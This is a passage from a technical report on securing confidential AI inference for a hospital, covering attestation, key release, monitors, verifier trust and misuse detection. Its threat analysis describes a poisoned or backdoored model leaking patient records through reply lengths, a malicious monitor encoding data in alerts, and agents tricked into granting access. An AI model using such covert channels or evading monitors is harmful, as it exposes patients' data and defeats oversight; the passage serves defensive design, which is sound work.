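### What each mechanism covers

| Mechanism | Compromised host | Compromised code | Compromised model | Who must still be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
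| Protected memory and attestation | Keeps administrators out, unless they can attack the hardware or forge reports | Shows which code started, but not whether it is safe | No protection | Chip makers and whoever guards the building |
| Conditional key release | Keeps the weights from unapproved machines | No protection if the code has approval | No protection | Anyone who can edit the release policy |
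| Code audit, reproducible build and public log | Works only with attestation | Finds some faults and exposes secret versions | No protection | Auditors and the makers of the build tools |
| Model hash and signed evaluation | Works only with attestation | Works only if the hashing code is sound | Detects a swapped model, but can miss a backdoor | The evaluator |
| Replay | Can detect altered answers | Can detect altered answers | Reproduces a poisoned model's answers as genuine | Whoever runs the replay machine |
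| Cryptographic proof | Detects altered answers, but doesn't hide records | Same | Accepts a poisoned model's answers as genuine | The authors of the proof-checking software |
| Outbound traffic limit | Slows theft of the weights | Slows theft of the weights | Slows theft of the weights | Whoever runs the network devices |
| Permission monitor | Works only inside a sound TEE | Works if the bad code can't reach it | Blocks forbidden actions, but not false answers | Whoever writes the rules |

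### When two layers fail together

Suppose an attacker controls the host's software and has hijacked the model with a poisoned document, but the chip is sound. The patient records stay encrypted in memory, and the monitor inside the TEE still blocks forbidden actions. The model could still leak records to the host through the length of its replies, because the host can see the size of each encrypted reply. If the host can distinguish 256 lengths, each reply carries eight bits, and a 400-bit name and diagnosis would leak in 50 replies. Making every reply the same size closes this channel, although the timing of replies could still carry information.

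A compromise of both the host and the code is worse, because the attacker can start an approved program that has an undiscovered flaw, exploit it inside the TEE and read both the records and the weights. Replay can still detect altered summaries because it runs on another company's machine. The traffic limit still slows the theft of the weights, but it doesn't protect the patient records, which are small enough to be sent out within the limit.

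Russinovich (2026) of Microsoft proposes a "virtual data diode", a control on network access designed to stop data from leaving a service even if the service is compromised. It could protect the records if it runs inside the protected area where the flawed program can't change it.

**Code and model.** Suppose the vendor's approved release contains a malicious gateway and a backdoored model, but the operator is honest. Attestation and the hash checks pass because the deployment matches the approved release. Replay reproduces a false summary because the trusted copy has the same backdoor. The operator's network rules can stop the gateway from sending records to outsiders, but only the doctor's check is likely to catch the false summary.

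An attacker who can forge attestation only has to compromise the host to expose the records and the weights. Replay on another manufacturer's chip can still detect altered answers.

### How NVIDIA divides trust

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what each party in its key-release architecture is responsible for and what it should be unable to access. In shortened form:

| Party | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
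|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the vendor) | Defining the approved software and protecting the model | The customer's infrastructure, data stores and platform logs |
| Data owner (the hospital) | Deciding what data may enter and what the service may log or keep | Readable weights and model keys |
| Supplier of the confidential computing software | Correct software, verifiable measurements, patches and enforcement of key release | Readable weights or customer data, unless a contract allows it |
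| Platform operator | Availability, correct scheduling and logs without sensitive data | Readable weights, model keys and decrypted memory |
| Application developer | Authorisation and logging under the hospital's policy | Readable weights and model keys |
| Key-release authority | Correct enforcement and auditing of the release policy | Administration of the servers, by default |
| End user | Supplying permitted inputs | The model's internals and administrative control |

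In the virtual-machine version of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, all these parties are outside the trust boundary of the environment where the model runs. That is true of their staff, but the vendor's program runs inside the boundary and reads the patient records. NVIDIA accordingly excludes several things from the protection it offers:

- a malicious image from the vendor
- flaws in the serving code
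- an application that logs the data it receives
- a compromised administrator of attestation or key release
- side channels and physical attacks
- loss of service, since the operator can delete the workload, block its network or refuse to run it

The list of exclusions therefore includes the hospital's main fear about the vendor, that its software might leak records. NVIDIA expects most parties to agree on signed files, permitted network paths and logging rules without reading all of each other's source code. For regulated data, it says a deployment may also need source review, an outside audit or evidence from a reproducible build. The hospital should treat these as requirements.

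### The verifier as a target

An attacker who can't break the TEE may do better to attack the verifier, whose approval gives access to everything. Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator of the decision process can change its rules without permission or by mistake, and that a compromised policy administrator could let in a machine that should be refused. They recommend monitoring these components and keeping an auditable log of every rule change. Someone who steals the rules can also learn which accounts are worth attacking. The hospital's list of reference values, for example, might reveal that a version with a known flaw still passes.

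Software agents now do some of this administration. Rose and colleagues point out that an agent may need only an access key to log in, where a person would also need a second factor, and that an attacker could trick the agent into granting access. The vendor can let an agent suggest a new reference value, but a person should approve it.

NVIDIA puts the reference values under the control of the key-release authority, while the vendor decides which measurements to approve. This arrangement protects the vendor only if the authority is independent of the operator. It doesn't determine which software the hospital should accept, so the hospital needs its own list of acceptable software.

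A chip maker that also runs the attestation service has a conflict of interest. NVIDIA, for example, runs a service that checks evidence from its own GPUs. If NVIDIA finds a serious flaw in those GPUs, a strict verdict could put many of its customers' machines out of use. Only the chip maker can certify its chips, but another organisation can judge the evidence. The hospital's verifier could check NVIDIA's certificates and apply stricter rules than NVIDIA's.

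Cloud providers can hold even more roles. In an example release policy for Azure, Microsoft's key service releases a key only after a report from Microsoft's attestation service. Thales' *Unlocking High Value Enterprise Data for Confidential AI* says that risk is concentrated when one provider manages the hardware, the attestation and the keys. Thales sells key management, so it benefits from this argument, but the argument is sound because the hospital would be relying on the company it wanted to check.

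The vendor can avoid relying on one verifier by splitting the key to the weights, K, among three verifiers. It picks a secret random number r and gives each verifier one share:

share 1 = K + r

share 2 = K + 2r

share 3 = K + 3r

Any two shares are enough to calculate the key. For example, 2 × share 1 − share 2 = K. If the calculations use remainders after division by a large prime, one share reveals nothing about the key, because r could be any number. Each verifier checks the server before sending its share to the TEE, which combines the shares. A single corrupt verifier can't release the key, and the server can still start if one verifier is offline. If each verifier is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, at least two of the three are available 99.9997% of the time.

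Splitting the key doesn't help against forged attestation, which could fool all three verifiers. Splitting also adds work if each manufacturer uses its own format for evidence. Rose and colleagues warn that proprietary formats can make it very expensive to leave a supplier after a security problem. For example, a verifier that can process only Intel's reports would be little use to a hospital that wanted to move to AMD after an attack on Intel's chips.

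### Monitoring for misuse without reading the prompts

A TEE that hides the hospital's prompts from the vendor also hides any attempt to misuse the model. Checking each request separately isn't enough to detect misuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a series of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a planned cyberattack.

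Anthropic responded by keeping customers' data for 30 days, starting with Claude Fable 5, which many regulated businesses found hard to accept. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes an alternative in which the data can stay in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of the data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, and send any warnings to the customer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the 30-day policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use these models.

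OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI receives only an alert's category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert and can investigate it.

Customer-held keys protect stored data, but the monitor still has to read it. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk from OpenAI, Tetali argues that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards against misuse. In the hospital's deployment, the monitor could run inside the TEE as part of the measured software. The hospital could then verify which monitor reads its records, and network rules could let only the short alerts out to the vendor.

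This design has several limits:

- **Alerts can leak data.** Suppose there are ten categories and four levels of severity, which makes 40 possible alerts. Each can carry about 5.3 bits, so a malicious monitor could send the 400-bit name and diagnosis in 76 alerts. The hospital should cap the number of alerts and investigate any sudden rise.
- **The monitor needs a memory.** As the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something. The stored history is another target for attackers.
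- **The customer holds the evidence.** This suits an honest hospital that wants to catch a thief using its account, but a customer who intends misuse could ignore the warnings or delete the history. OpenAI can at least act on the category and severity.
- **Appeals may expose records.** If the monitor mistakes a question about poisoning for an attempt to make a poison, the hospital may have to show OpenAI the prompt to clear its name.
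- **Auditors and attackers want the same information.** The hospital needs to know how the monitor works, but publishing its rules would help people avoid them. A confidential audit in a TEE could reduce this conflict.

OpenAI also makes one exception to zero data retention. US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for manual review. A hospital that treats children should ask what would happen to a clinical photograph flagged by mistake.

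### Use in late 2026

Attested inference is already in large consumer products. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

Businesses have fewer choices among the leading developers. On November 25, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was testing Private Inference, which processes prompts in attested environments, with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI is still adding the necessary computing capacity and has given no date for general release. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not published a price.

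Anthropic has not announced a comparable product. It has published a design with Pattern Labs and says in its summary of that work that it is "researching and building" the technology. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards control where data is stored and who reviews it, but the announcement doesn't offer customers attestation of the server that runs the model.

Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the Canadian developer Cohere now uses confidential computing in its single-customer service to keep data from both itself and the cloud provider. Cohere also plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can check whether it logs or leaks data.

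Smaller companies such as NEAR AI, Venice and Tinfoil also sell attested inference, but few people use it. Miller estimates that TEE providers handle at most 125 billion tokens a day, or 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion that pass through OpenRouter. Phala alone received 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter in the month before November 11, and none after that date. In *Is private inference real yet?*, Miller rated Tinfoil above several competitors because the settings its operator controls could not affect the path that prompts take.

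Limited hardware support is one obstacle to wider use. The blogger elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's AI chips (TPUs) did not yet support confidential computing. Anthropic runs its models on TPUs, Amazon's chips and NVIDIA's GPUs, so a design for NVIDIA's hardware covers only part of its service. Speed is a smaller obstacle now that protected GPUs lose little performance on many workloads.

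Customers also struggle to verify existing services. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open design for ordinary TEEs, says the assurances of Google's Private AI Compute are difficult to check. Homomorphic encryption would avoid the need to trust a TEE, but THOR, a system cited in *OpenPcc* that uses it, produces only about 0.2 tokens per second. At that rate, a 500-token patient summary would take about 42 minutes.

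*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use. The basic technology for 15 is already in commercial production, but Ansari rated none of the 20 as adequate when a highly capable state is running the model.
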